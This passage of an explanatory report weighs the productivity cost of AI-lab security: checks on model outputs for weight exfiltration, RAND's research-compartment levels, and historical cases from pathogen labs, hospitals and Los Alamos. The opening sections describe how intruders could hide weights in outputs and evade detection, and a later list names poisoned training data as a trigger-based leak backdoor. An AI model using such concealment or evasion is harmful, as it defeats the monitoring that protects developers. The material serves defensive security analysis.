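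Another way is to check that the answers are genuine, because an intruder who controls the machine could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. A model uses random numbers to choose between likely words. If the company records the starting point for those numbers, a separate trusted machine can repeat the request and should produce almost the same answer. An answer that differs too much suggests tampering. In their 2025 work on verification, Rinberg and colleagues cut the amount that an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the outgoing information. If a one-terabyte model sends out a terabyte a day, stealing it would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They tested models of 3 to 30 billion weights, which are much smaller than the leading ones. The protection also works only if the intruder doesn't control the trusted machine.

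False alarms still reduce productivity to some extent, because somebody has to investigate them. They happen because even uncompromised machines round numbers slightly differently, so their outputs don't match perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues reported a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a company that generated 10 million tokens a second and checked them all would wrongly flag about 1,000 every second.

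Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence of a leak over many answers before raising an alarm. Their method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the traffic stays similar to the traffic used to set it up. In simulations with four models, it caught the less well-informed of two kinds of attacker every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged honest traffic. Some slower leaks by the better-informed attacker went undetected for all 250 answers in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that stealing the full weights this slowly might be impractical, but small secrets could still get out.

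By October 2026 Anthropic had a prototype that ran on real customer traffic and checked that answers came from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company also began signing its internal traffic cryptographically, which has already exposed one extremely rare, harmless fault. Such checks can help engineers find ordinary bugs as well as detect theft.

### What the cap took from other security work

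Bandwidth controls take up the security team's time even when researchers hardly notice them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that Anthropic's ASL-3 work concentrated on a handful of measures, especially these controls. Karnofsky calls them "a pretty good bet" while allowing room for debate. The worry is that this emphasis led the company to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack, including those unrelated to weights.

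The worry is reasonable, because a cap on outgoing data blocks only one way of doing harm. Greenblatt pointed out that an intruder could still run the model unsupervised where it is, or take a storage device out of the building. A cap around the weights also doesn't protect the kind of office software through which Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems.

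## Why does protecting research ideas cost more than protecting weights?

A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect research ideas, because they take up so little data. Under a cap that would make a terabyte of weights take a year to send out, a ten-page description of a training method, at about 30 kilobytes, would take about a second. An engineer could also remember the main points and tell someone.

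Security researchers call such ideas algorithmic insights: techniques or know-how that make AI more capable or more efficient to train or use. A company can keep its weights on guarded servers and forbid copies anywhere else, but an insight is spread across code, design documents, chat messages, whiteboards and the memories of everyone who has worked on it. To protect it, the company has to restrict where its staff talk, which devices they carry, where they travel and whom they work with.

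For example, an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) relays the FBI's account that executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and technical progress. The engineer had also allegedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and the places where executives met. Restricting access to room calendars would slow down everyone who needs to book a meeting.

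### What makes an insight worth stealing

In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends its 2024 work on weights to research ideas. These include methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more cheaply. The study cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year ahead needs about a third as much computing power as its rivals for the same result.

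A thief with stolen weights can use one model immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these can still sell the method to someone who has them.

Some insights stay valuable for years, but others lose their value within a few weeks because a competitor discovers the same thing. Slowing a team down by a month to protect a three-week lead makes little sense.

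A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a trick that fits into a few sentences. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is simple enough that it could leak through an overheard phone call. A company therefore can't rely on guarding a few large, obvious secrets.

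### How RAND studied the problem

In May 2025 RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco with 20 participants, ten in the room and ten who contributed separately. Beforehand, participants filled in worksheets about which attacks were feasible for which attackers and which security measures would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature and collected comments on a draft.

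The researchers used the ratings to calculate gap scores, which compare how capable the experts thought an attacker was with how well they thought the defences would hold. The researchers used these scores to find levels that were too weak or too strong, but the scores do not measure lost work.

Four of the experts specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in attacks that work through people, but only one in AI research. People who had run research teams under such rules might have judged the loss of productivity to be larger or smaller.

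The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the study of weights. RAND carried over 38 of them and added six. Five of the new ones involve people seeing, hearing or remembering something:

- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- knowledge that former employees take with them
- elicitation, in which a spy draws a researcher into a friendly technical conversation without revealing why.

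The remaining one is poisoned training data, which could teach a model to leak secrets when it meets a certain trigger.

The workshop participants considered attacks through people the most serious category. Elicitation is a particular problem for research organisations because researchers go to conferences to talk about their work and may not know which details are secret. The participants also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, careless configuration and indiscreet former employees.

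### What changes at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, aimed at the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes the ones below it. A company also has to protect its weights to a suitable level first, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so the cost of protecting insights comes on top of the cost of protecting weights. A company might reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

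A researcher would notice almost none of the security measures at ISL1. The company monitors important computers for signs of attack and turns off macros, which are small programs inside documents.

ISL2 brings small inconveniences. Researchers can install only approved browser extensions and may not send sensitive findings by text message or personal email. The bigger change is that teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, which would presumably affect researchers who used to read other teams' work out of curiosity. RAND counts ISL2 among the levels with a minimal burden, but also calls this restriction on sharing a meaningful departure from the open culture of many organisations.

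At ISL3, everyone who handles the insights starts to notice the constraints. The company formally divides information into compartments, so that each person sees only what their job requires. Each compartment has a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. Researchers can't use their own devices or USB drives, and software restricts copying, printing and screenshots. They must clear their desks and whiteboards, and wait for a review before using a new code library. Monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour. RAND considers this manageable, since defence contractors and other regulated firms already work similarly.

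ISL4 restricts where and how people work. Systems that run the most sensitive methods are air-gapped. Secure buildings have no Wi-Fi, and staff leave their phones outside and are searched on the way out. Staff can work remotely only from a few approved offices. They also need permission for foreign travel and must submit for review any papers and blog posts that might touch on sensitive work. Those with the most sensitive access must report any relationship that could expose them to pressure.

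ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run on another firm's servers, because using them means sending information there. An AI developer could run its own assistant locally, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal one team's secret code to another through its suggestions. Each compartment might therefore need a separate assistant, which would have access to less of the company's code and probably be less useful.

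Another ISL4 measure is the canary trap. The company gives people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe or a parameter setting, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Unless the company chooses the differences carefully, a researcher could waste an experiment on a recipe that is deliberately wrong.

At ISL5, staff may discuss protected insights only in approved secure areas and may not work on them remotely. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. For some insights, the company gives access only to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many of the foreign technical staff at American AI companies. Staff face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. RAND expects that the facilities could take years to build and that companies would probably need government help.

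Some of this has precedent in the industry. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly requires employees to surrender their passports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

### One question at every level

RAND illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data and wants to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different data mixtures.

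| Level | How Chen gets an answer | What an intruder in Chen's account could reach |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments or special protection | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | Chen reads the recipe in the other team's files | The recipe and other teams' insights |
| ISL2 | Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | Chen's team's files and the summary |
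| ISL3 | The compartment's owner authorises a colleague to write a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | The same, but repeated requests to many compartments would raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen's copy | The same, but investigators could trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | An administrator passes on the request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a storage device | Chen's own compartment and the summary, with no network route to any other |

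In this example, ISL2 gives the largest gain for the least effort. The intruder no longer gets the recipe, and the company needs only a couple of extra messages to achieve that. But ISL2 relies on managers' judgement, and no technical barrier stops the other team's leader from sending Chen the full recipe. ISL3 and above add that barrier, but they also add work to every question.

As an illustration, suppose 200 researchers each send one question a week to another compartment, and each answer takes colleagues three hours to write and check. The answers would take 600 hours a week, which is 7.5% of the group's 8,000 working hours, or the full-time work of 15 people. This total excludes the time researchers spend waiting for answers, and any follow-up question has to go through the same process.

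### Why separation is especially costly in AI research

Many advances come from combining two ideas, and a researcher who, unlike Chen, has never heard of one of them can't request a summary of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the ISL5 ban on belonging to two top compartments is particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

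One of the insights they list is quantised low-rank adaptation, a method published in 2023. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra numbers instead of all the weights. Together they let researchers fine-tune a large model on much less hardware. RAND classes quantisation as a way to run models more cheaply and low-rank adaptation as a way to improve them after their initial training. If both ideas had been secret, a company that divided its research by those categories would have restricted them to separate teams, and perhaps nobody would have combined them.

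The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of compartments. Five compartments make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. A company could give a few senior researchers access to every compartment, but they would become extremely valuable targets, and ISL5 forbids this for the top compartments.

Separation also hides failures. The workshop participants counted knowing what doesn't work as an insight. If five teams each spend two weeks on the same bad idea because none of them can see the others' results, the company loses ten weeks of work instead of two. Managers can count access requests and waiting times more easily than unnecessary experiments or missed ideas.

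A company can reduce these losses by drawing its compartments differently. RAND suggests, for example, separating existing capabilities from future plans, or general methods from those specific to dangerous capabilities. Ideas that people are likely to combine can then stay together, but an intruder who gets into a larger compartment finds more in it.

### OpenAI's project tents

OpenAI has tried something similar. *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) relays a July 2025 *Financial Times* report, which cited unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI was using a system called tenting. Only staff approved for a project could get information about it, and the rule covered conversations as well as code and data. While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, only approved staff could discuss the project in shared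 office spaces, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

SiliconANGLE reports that tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. An all-or-nothing rule hurts productivity because people outside the tent can't get information they need, and it hurts security because people inside see more than they need. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to the particular things they needed. That should help with both problems, but somebody has to decide what each person needs access to.

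OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider security effort and not a response to any particular incident, according to The Decoder. All the accounts of the slowdown are based on one newspaper report that cited anonymous sources, and none includes a figure. Tenting may have delayed o1, but it didn't stop the project, which OpenAI released in 2024.

### The colloquium at Los Alamos

The best-known dispute over compartmentalisation took place in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know everything their job required and nothing else. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves argued that this rule also improved efficiency because it made people "stick to their knitting".

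J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. He thought they needed to know about one another's problems, so he held a regular colloquium where scientific staff from different divisions could discuss them. Groves disliked the colloquium but put up with it. The army had put the laboratory on a remote, fenced site, censored the mail and restricted travel. Los Alamos was in effect one large compartment with tight security around it. Scientists could talk fairly freely at work, but they had less privacy and less freedom to travel.

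The physicist Richard Feynman described some of the problems secrecy caused in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. At the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, secrecy endangered people's lives as well as the schedule. Staff didn't know enough about chain reactions to store the material safely until Los Alamos got permission to explain the danger.

Feynman also described a group at Los Alamos that ran calculating machines without knowing what the calculations were for. The group solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, it solved nine in three months, nine times the rate. Feynman credited the explanation, but the group had also found a way to work on several problems at once, and he was telling the story some thirty years later. His account is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect.

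The openness also carried a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments might have limited what he could learn, but he worked on the bomb's implosion design and would have known a great deal about it anyway.

An AI company would struggle to copy the arrangement in peacetime, because its researchers can take a job with a competitor that lets them live at home.

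### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The experts in RAND's 2026 study agreed that compartments are essential for protecting insights and that insiders are a primary risk. They also largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, but they were divided over physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

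As in RAND's study of weights, the measures that would disrupt work most were highly controversial. The experts generally didn't dispute that strong security was needed or that it would disrupt work, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the disruption in a particular organisation.

Whether an insight is worth protecting depends on how valuable it is, how soon others will discover it and who is trying to steal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave those judgements to the companies. Experts on both sides already accept the threat, so further proof that spies are interested in AI research would probably change few minds. It would help more to know how much work the restrictions prevent. The study did not measure this, and its statements about lost productivity rest on expert judgement.

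## How large is the productivity cost where it has been measured?

AI developers are well placed to measure how much work their security rules prevent, but Anthropic has published no figure from its isolated environments, and press accounts of OpenAI's project tents don't include one.

Outsiders can't narrow down the loss in productivity much either. In a forum post discussing the Mistral leak, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed that outside auditors examine AI models in the kind of secure room that intelligence agencies use. Auditors would hand over their phones and could then work freely with the weights, but would find it very hard to take data out. In a footnote, they ask whether this would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten, and leave the question for later work. An audit that takes 100 days in an ordinary office would then take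 125, 200 or 1,000 days, respectively.

Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auditors work more slowly in a secure room than they would at home with a private copy of the weights. But a company worried about leaks may let auditors do nothing more than send questions to the model, which Volkov and colleagues argue makes interpretability work almost impossible. A room that halves an auditor's speed could still be an improvement on that.

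Researchers and government auditors have tried to measure the cost in other fields. Their results depend just as heavily on what they compared the restricted work with.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

American rules on dangerous germs resemble an AI company's controls on weights because both protect something small and valuable by limiting who may handle it. The government keeps a list of germs and toxins that could be used as weapons, called select agents. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving them. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the post made 22 people ill, five of whom died.

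The PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 then extended the rules to every laboratory that kept a select agent. Each laboratory had to decide who needed access and send their names and fingerprints to the government for a background check. The laws barred people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries the US considers supporters of terrorism.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman (2010) studied how these laws affected research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers from before and after 2002, corrected for those that the laws didn't affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with research funding data from two databases. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws didn't cover. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) gives their results in papers per million dollars.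 The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But papers on the control organism, which faced no new security rules, also became more expensive, by a factor of 1.5. Dividing by that factor leaves anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive as before and Ebola papers only 1.5 times. The adjustment is uncertain because Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* describes the control organism's figures as unchanged, which would make the adjustment unnecessary.

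The security rules probably don't account for all of the remaining increase. After the laws, researchers published many more anthrax and Ebola papers each year, but funding grew even faster. New money often pays first for buildings, equipment and training, and the papers come years later, so papers per dollar might have fallen for a while regardless of the rules. The control organism corrects for this only if its funding grew at a similar rate. A better control would be a germ that received a similar increase in funding but no new restrictions.

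Morse points out that the study also didn't account for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories, or for universities charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. Morse co-chaired the government committee that designed the original rules and so isn't a neutral critic, but the objections are sound. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

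Interviews give a clearer idea of where the time and money went. Casman, who led the study, said some researchers reported that their work took twice as long because of the paperwork (Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*). Staff had to record precise volumes even when moving drops of a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Researchers also said research money was paying for cameras, guards and walls. In a separate survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for the required security upgrades.

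Researchers also lost a lot of time waiting. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, told Grant that in 1998 it had taken about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months just to train in a lower-security one. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany that had been taken from an American soldier who died of the infection. The two laws weren't the only cause of these delays. The Army had added rules of its own, newcomers needed medical and psychological tests, and other countries had tightened their laws too.

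Fewer scientists left the field than some people had predicted. More than one prominent researcher publicly gave up select-agent work rather than comply. But CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), a university summary of the study, reports no mass exodus and no loss of collaboration within the US. New scientists joined the field after the laws, though many didn't stay. Some of those who left may have been students who had finished their degrees. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

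Papers per dollar can't measure everything researchers lost. Some curators reportedly destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them, so no one could use those samples in later research. Nobody knows how many collections were lost this way, and Morse notes that others may already have been lost for lack of money.

The security benefit is even harder to measure than the cost. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments. But without comparable records from before the rules took effect, it is impossible to tell how many thefts the rules prevented. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents, though many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers.

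### Hospitals after a data breach

A patient with a suspected heart attack needs an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within minutes, so even a small delay from a security measure could matter. In *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality*, Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) looked for such an effect in American hospitals that had reported a data breach.

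Hospitals usually tighten their security after a breach. They might add a login step or make unattended computers lock sooner. Each change delays nurses and doctors by only a few seconds at a time, but they may have to log in many times during a shift, sometimes with a patient waiting.

Choi and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average wait for an ECG rises from 8 to 10 minutes at hospitals that have had a breach, and from 8 to 9 minutes at those that haven't. The method assumes that waits at the breached hospitals would have risen by a minute anyway, so it attributes only the other minute to the breach and whatever followed it. This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the breaches.

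A study of hospital data breaches found that, after a breach, patients waited longer for an ECG and more heart-attack patients died within 30 days, compared with the trend at other hospitals. The study attributed this to security procedures introduced after the breach. That explanation is plausible but indirect, because the study used the breach as a stand-in for the procedures and didn't observe how each hospital's staff logged in before and afterwards.

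A breach can harm care in other ways. According to *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, the official American definition of a breach covers anything from lost or stolen records to hacking. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a hospital's data and demand money for the key. Staff at Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center in California reportedly lost access to parts of the network in such an attack, and the hospital paid $17,000 to get it back. The attack could have slowed treatment there even if the hospital never changed its log-in rules. A breach may also cost a hospital money it would have spent on staff, or take up its managers' attention for months.

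Comparing different kinds of breach would help separate these explanations. A stolen laptop exposes patients' records but doesn't shut down the emergency department's computers, so if ECGs also became slower after laptop thefts, new procedures would be a more likely cause than the disruption of an attack. Measuring how long ECGs stay slow would also help, because a hospital normally restores its computers long before it relaxes its security rules.

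In a 2019 industry survey, more than 80% of responding hospitals said they had experienced a significant security incident in the past year. Many hospitals in the comparison group, which had no reported breach, may therefore have tightened their security too. If they did, the difference between the groups understates the effect of the procedures.

Even if new procedures did cause the delay, the result would apply to those that hospitals introduced after something had gone wrong, possibly in a hurry. A hospital that planned the same protection carefully might lose less time.

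### Logging in at an office

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked 25 of its employees to record every time they had to prove who they were over 24 hours, such as by typing a password or showing a badge to a guard (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014, *Authentication Diary Study*). It then interviewed each participant about the experience.

The participants recorded an average of 23 such events each. The true number was probably higher, because many left out events outside work and some didn't record showing their badges. One participant overcounted by including unlocking a car.

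Steves and colleagues didn't convert these events into lost working hours, so this rough estimate uses assumed times. If each event takes 15 seconds, 23 of them take about six minutes, or 1.2% of an eight-hour day. If each one also breaks the person's concentration for two minutes, the total rises to 52 minutes, or nearly 11%. A company that measured only log-in times could therefore miss most of the loss.

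Repetition annoyed the participants most. Their work computers locked after 15 minutes, so anyone who spent that long reading a printed document or talking to a colleague had to log in again. Participants also had to keep track of many passwords, often with different rules. They valued security and understood why they had to log in, but the daily effort often seemed greater than the benefit.

They reduced the effort by reusing one password across several systems, basing passwords on a pattern, keeping written notes somewhere safe or using a password manager. Some also gave up optional work, such as doing a bit extra from home in the evening, because logging in was too much trouble. An employer would struggle to notice this loss, since these employees still completed their required work and no system recorded what they chose not to do.

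The study is good evidence that such decisions happen, but weak evidence of how often. It covered 25 people for one day at a single employer, which writes security guidance and may have stricter rules than most. It had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more the same people would have done with fewer log-ins.

### The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory provides a much larger example. On 16 July 2004, its director stopped all but the most critical work. Nine days earlier, staff had reported two classified computer disks missing, and a laser had since partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing the required eye protection. Investigators later established that the disks had never existed. Staff had created inventory numbers for them and later falsified the records to hide the error.

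*Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by the US government's auditor, GAO, examined how much the shutdown cost. The laboratory grouped 384 activities by risk. Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computer work, had restarted by mid-August. Most of the 18 riskiest, which included work with nuclear materials or classified disks, restarted between October and February. Some tests continued throughout under special supervision and didn't return to normal until May 2005.

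The laboratory put the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees the laboratory, calculated an upper limit of $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how its staff spent their time.

Much of the difference comes from how the two organisations treated a department that had partly restarted. GAO illustrates this with an imaginary department that spends $10,000 a day on labour. Its staff spend 40% of their time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work.

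| Work that has restarted | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk and moderate-risk | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The laboratory's method relied on managers' estimates of how their staff divided their time. NNSA couldn't verify those estimates, so it counted a whole department as idle until all its work had restarted. NNSA also included the full cost of administration and other support. If the laboratory had counted support for work that was still suspended, its estimate would have risen to about $155 million.

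Los Alamos cost about $2 billion a year to run, so the two original estimates amount to about 6% and 18% of a year's spending. But both measure money spent during the shutdown, not the value of lost work. Some scientists who couldn't run experiments wrote papers or caught up on less urgent projects, so their time wasn't wasted, although they might have preferred to spend it differently. The estimates also leave out the cost of later delays and of fixing 3,047 less urgent safety and security problems that the laboratory found during the shutdown.

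Keeping better records would also have been expensive. The laboratory said tracking staff time properly from the start would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes. When NNSA later asked staff to correct their records from October onwards, the laboratory said this would take over 16,000 hours and cost about $1.6 million.

The shutdown also delayed work elsewhere. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, couldn't build 300 components costing $75,000 each because Los Alamos supplied one of the parts. The Air Force couldn't discuss a recalled satellite part with Los Alamos engineers. A project to dismantle the cores of surplus nuclear weapons lost an estimated $14 million. Most programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to their managers, partly because they had dropped less important tests and given scientists less time to analyse results. These cuts preserved almost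 all the major deadlines but left less room to deal with unexpected findings.

The laboratory at Los Alamos dealt with safety and security together, so the cost cannot all be attributed to security. GAO lists 11 safety incidents in the 15 months before the shutdown, including burns, radiation exposure and electrical accidents. A separate order gives a clearer figure for the cost of security. A week after the shutdown, the Department of Energy told all its sites to stop using their most sensitive classified disks until they had counted and secured them. Sites other than Los Alamos reported costs totalling $13.2 million, and almost all were working normally again within six weeks.

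That total mainly covers counting disks, destroying unused ones, writing procedures and training staff. Most sites estimated their costs, and several offices reported none because they considered the work minimal or part of their normal duties. The total probably also leaves out much of the disruption to research. At the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, for example, safety studies for two weapons fell behind, one by about three months and the other by about six, mainly because staff couldn't use information on disks during the Los Alamos shutdown.

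The laboratory did reduce its security problem. It had already cut its stock of classified disks and drives from more than 80,000 to about 35,000. During the shutdown it cut the number to 20,000 and moved them into 20 central libraries, which left security specialists with far fewer places to check. Scientists presumably spent more time fetching disks than when they kept them in their own offices, but GAO didn't measure this continuing loss of time.

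### Secret patents in the Second World War

Some losses take years to appear. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses wartime patents to examine what happened when the American government made thousands of inventors keep their work secret.

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. From 1940 the US patent office could suspend an application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publication might harm national defence. It issued secrecy orders for about 11,200 applications during the war, roughly one in 25, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic materials. An inventor who broke an order risked losing the patent, paying a $10,000 fine and spending up to two years in prison.

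The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once on 30 November 1945, so Gross could compare inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time. An application from 1940 might have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross combined records of nearly 2.5 million patents from 1920 to 1979 with government files that identified about three-quarters of the secret applications. Gross left out patents from the Manhattan Project, most of which stayed secret after the war.

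Companies that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped applying for patents. The effect was strongest among companies that had no part in the government's wartime research, and large companies were less affected than small ones. Evidence from the chemical company Du Pont suggests that secrecy also delayed the sale of products based on inventions under the orders.

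Other inventors built less on ideas that had been secret for a long time. Patents cite earlier ones that they draw on, and ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), summarising an earlier version of the research, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer. That difference is hard to interpret without ordinary patents from the same years, since inventions from 1945 might have attracted more citations anyway. But Gross also found signs of "a missing generation of follow-on invention", meaning that inventions that would have built on the secret ones never appeared.

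Patents are an imperfect measure of invention. A company that feared another secrecy order might have continued its research without applying for a patent, so Gross's data could show a decline in patenting where little research was lost. The war also changed which companies did research and who paid for it, which makes the effect of secrecy harder to isolate.

Secrecy did seem to keep ideas from the enemy. Gross searched for new technical terms from the titles of secret patents and found few mentions of them in other patents or publications until after the war. But secrecy also kept the ideas from American inventors who could have improved them.

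An AI company that keeps a training method secret from competitors imposes a similar loss mostly on others, so it has little reason to take that loss into account. If it also hides the method from its own teams, it bears more of the loss itself.

### Applying the figures to an AI company

The same kinds of productivity loss occur in very different workplaces. People wait for a clearance, a virus sample or a part from a closed laboratory. They abandon work that no longer seems worth the trouble, and a few leave for a less restricted field. Others never build on an idea because they don't know it exists. An AI company that restricts access to its weights and methods should expect some of each loss, but it can't estimate how much from these studies.

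Estimates of lost productivity vary widely. The adjusted figures imply that researchers produced 73% fewer papers per dollar on anthrax and 34% fewer on Ebola. The laboratory's own estimate for the Los Alamos shutdown comes to 6% of a year's spending. Averaging these results into a single percentage would be meaningless, because papers per dollar, salaries paid during a shutdown and citations of patents measure different things.

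The studies also measure the combined effect of whole sets of rules, which often covered an entire field or site. An AI company can apply its strictest rules to a small group. If a rule halves the output of 50 researchers in a company of 2,000 and doesn't affect anyone else, the company loses the equivalent of 1.25% of its total labour. The loss could still be serious if everyone else's work depends on theirs.

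Delay also matters more in AI than in a field like biology, where a disease will usually still need studying after a nine-month wait for clearance. AI methods improve so quickly that a new employee who waits that long might find the project they were hired for already out of date.

Finally, AI research uses extremely expensive equipment. If a researcher waits a day for permission to run an experiment, the company can often give the chips to someone else, and loses little more than part of the researcher's day. But if a missing approval holds up a large training run, thousands of chips may stand idle, which would cost far more than the salary of the person waiting. Los Alamos had a smaller version of this problem at its magnet laboratory, where visiting scientists lost at least 135 days of magnet time. The laboratory sent some of them home, and the shutdown also delayed construction of a new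 magnet by two months.

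## Why is the trade-off so hard to escape?

Pathogen laboratories, hospitals and offices have very different security rules, yet all seem to get less work done because of them. An AI company could not avoid all of this loss by copying the best rules, because badly written rules are only one cause. There are at least five others, and good rules remove only part of each. Some are stronger than others, and none affects every kind of work.

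### Workers and thieves do the same things

An engineer moving a model to another data centre and a thief stealing it both copy its weights, and they may even type the same commands. They differ in what they plan to do with the copy, which a computer can't observe. A security rule therefore has to rely on things like whose account is making the copy, when, and where the copy is going. The engineer can't work if the rule bans copying, but a rule that lets the engineer copy the weights also lets anyone who has taken over the engineer's account do so.

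Checking people instead of actions helps only up to a point. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that foreign states are trying to get into American AI companies by recruiting insiders and by applying for remote jobs under false identities. Some applicants have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and ordinary background checks may not catch them. Honest employees can also let a thief in, and even a perfect background check on the employee would not reveal the thief. Liu, Wang and Camp, in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, use the term "inadvertent insiders" for trusted staff who mean no harm but whose carelessness lets an outsider use their access.

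A company can also watch for unusual behaviour, but theft is so rare that nearly all the alarms will be false. Suppose staff make 100,000 requests for access to the weights in a year, one of them comes from a thief, and monitoring software flags 1% of the honest ones. Even if the software is certain to flag the thief, the security team has to investigate about 1,000 false alarms a year, or four each working day, which is manageable. But a patient thief will imitate an ordinary request, and if the company makes the software more sensitive to catch him, so that it flags 10% of honest requests, the team gets 40 false alarms a day.

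Blocking theft without blocking honest work is hardest when both rely on broad permissions, such as copying files or running new code. It is much easier when a thief has to do something that staff almost never do. Few people need to send a terabyte to an outside server in their daily work, so a cap on outgoing data can block such a transfer without anyone having to judge the sender's motives. The cap becomes a problem when honest work also requires large transfers, as training across several sites does.

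### Nobody knows in advance what research will need

Least privilege works only if somebody knows what access each task needs. It was one of eight design principles for secure computer systems published in 1975. Another was that protection should be easy to use, so that people would routinely apply it correctly.

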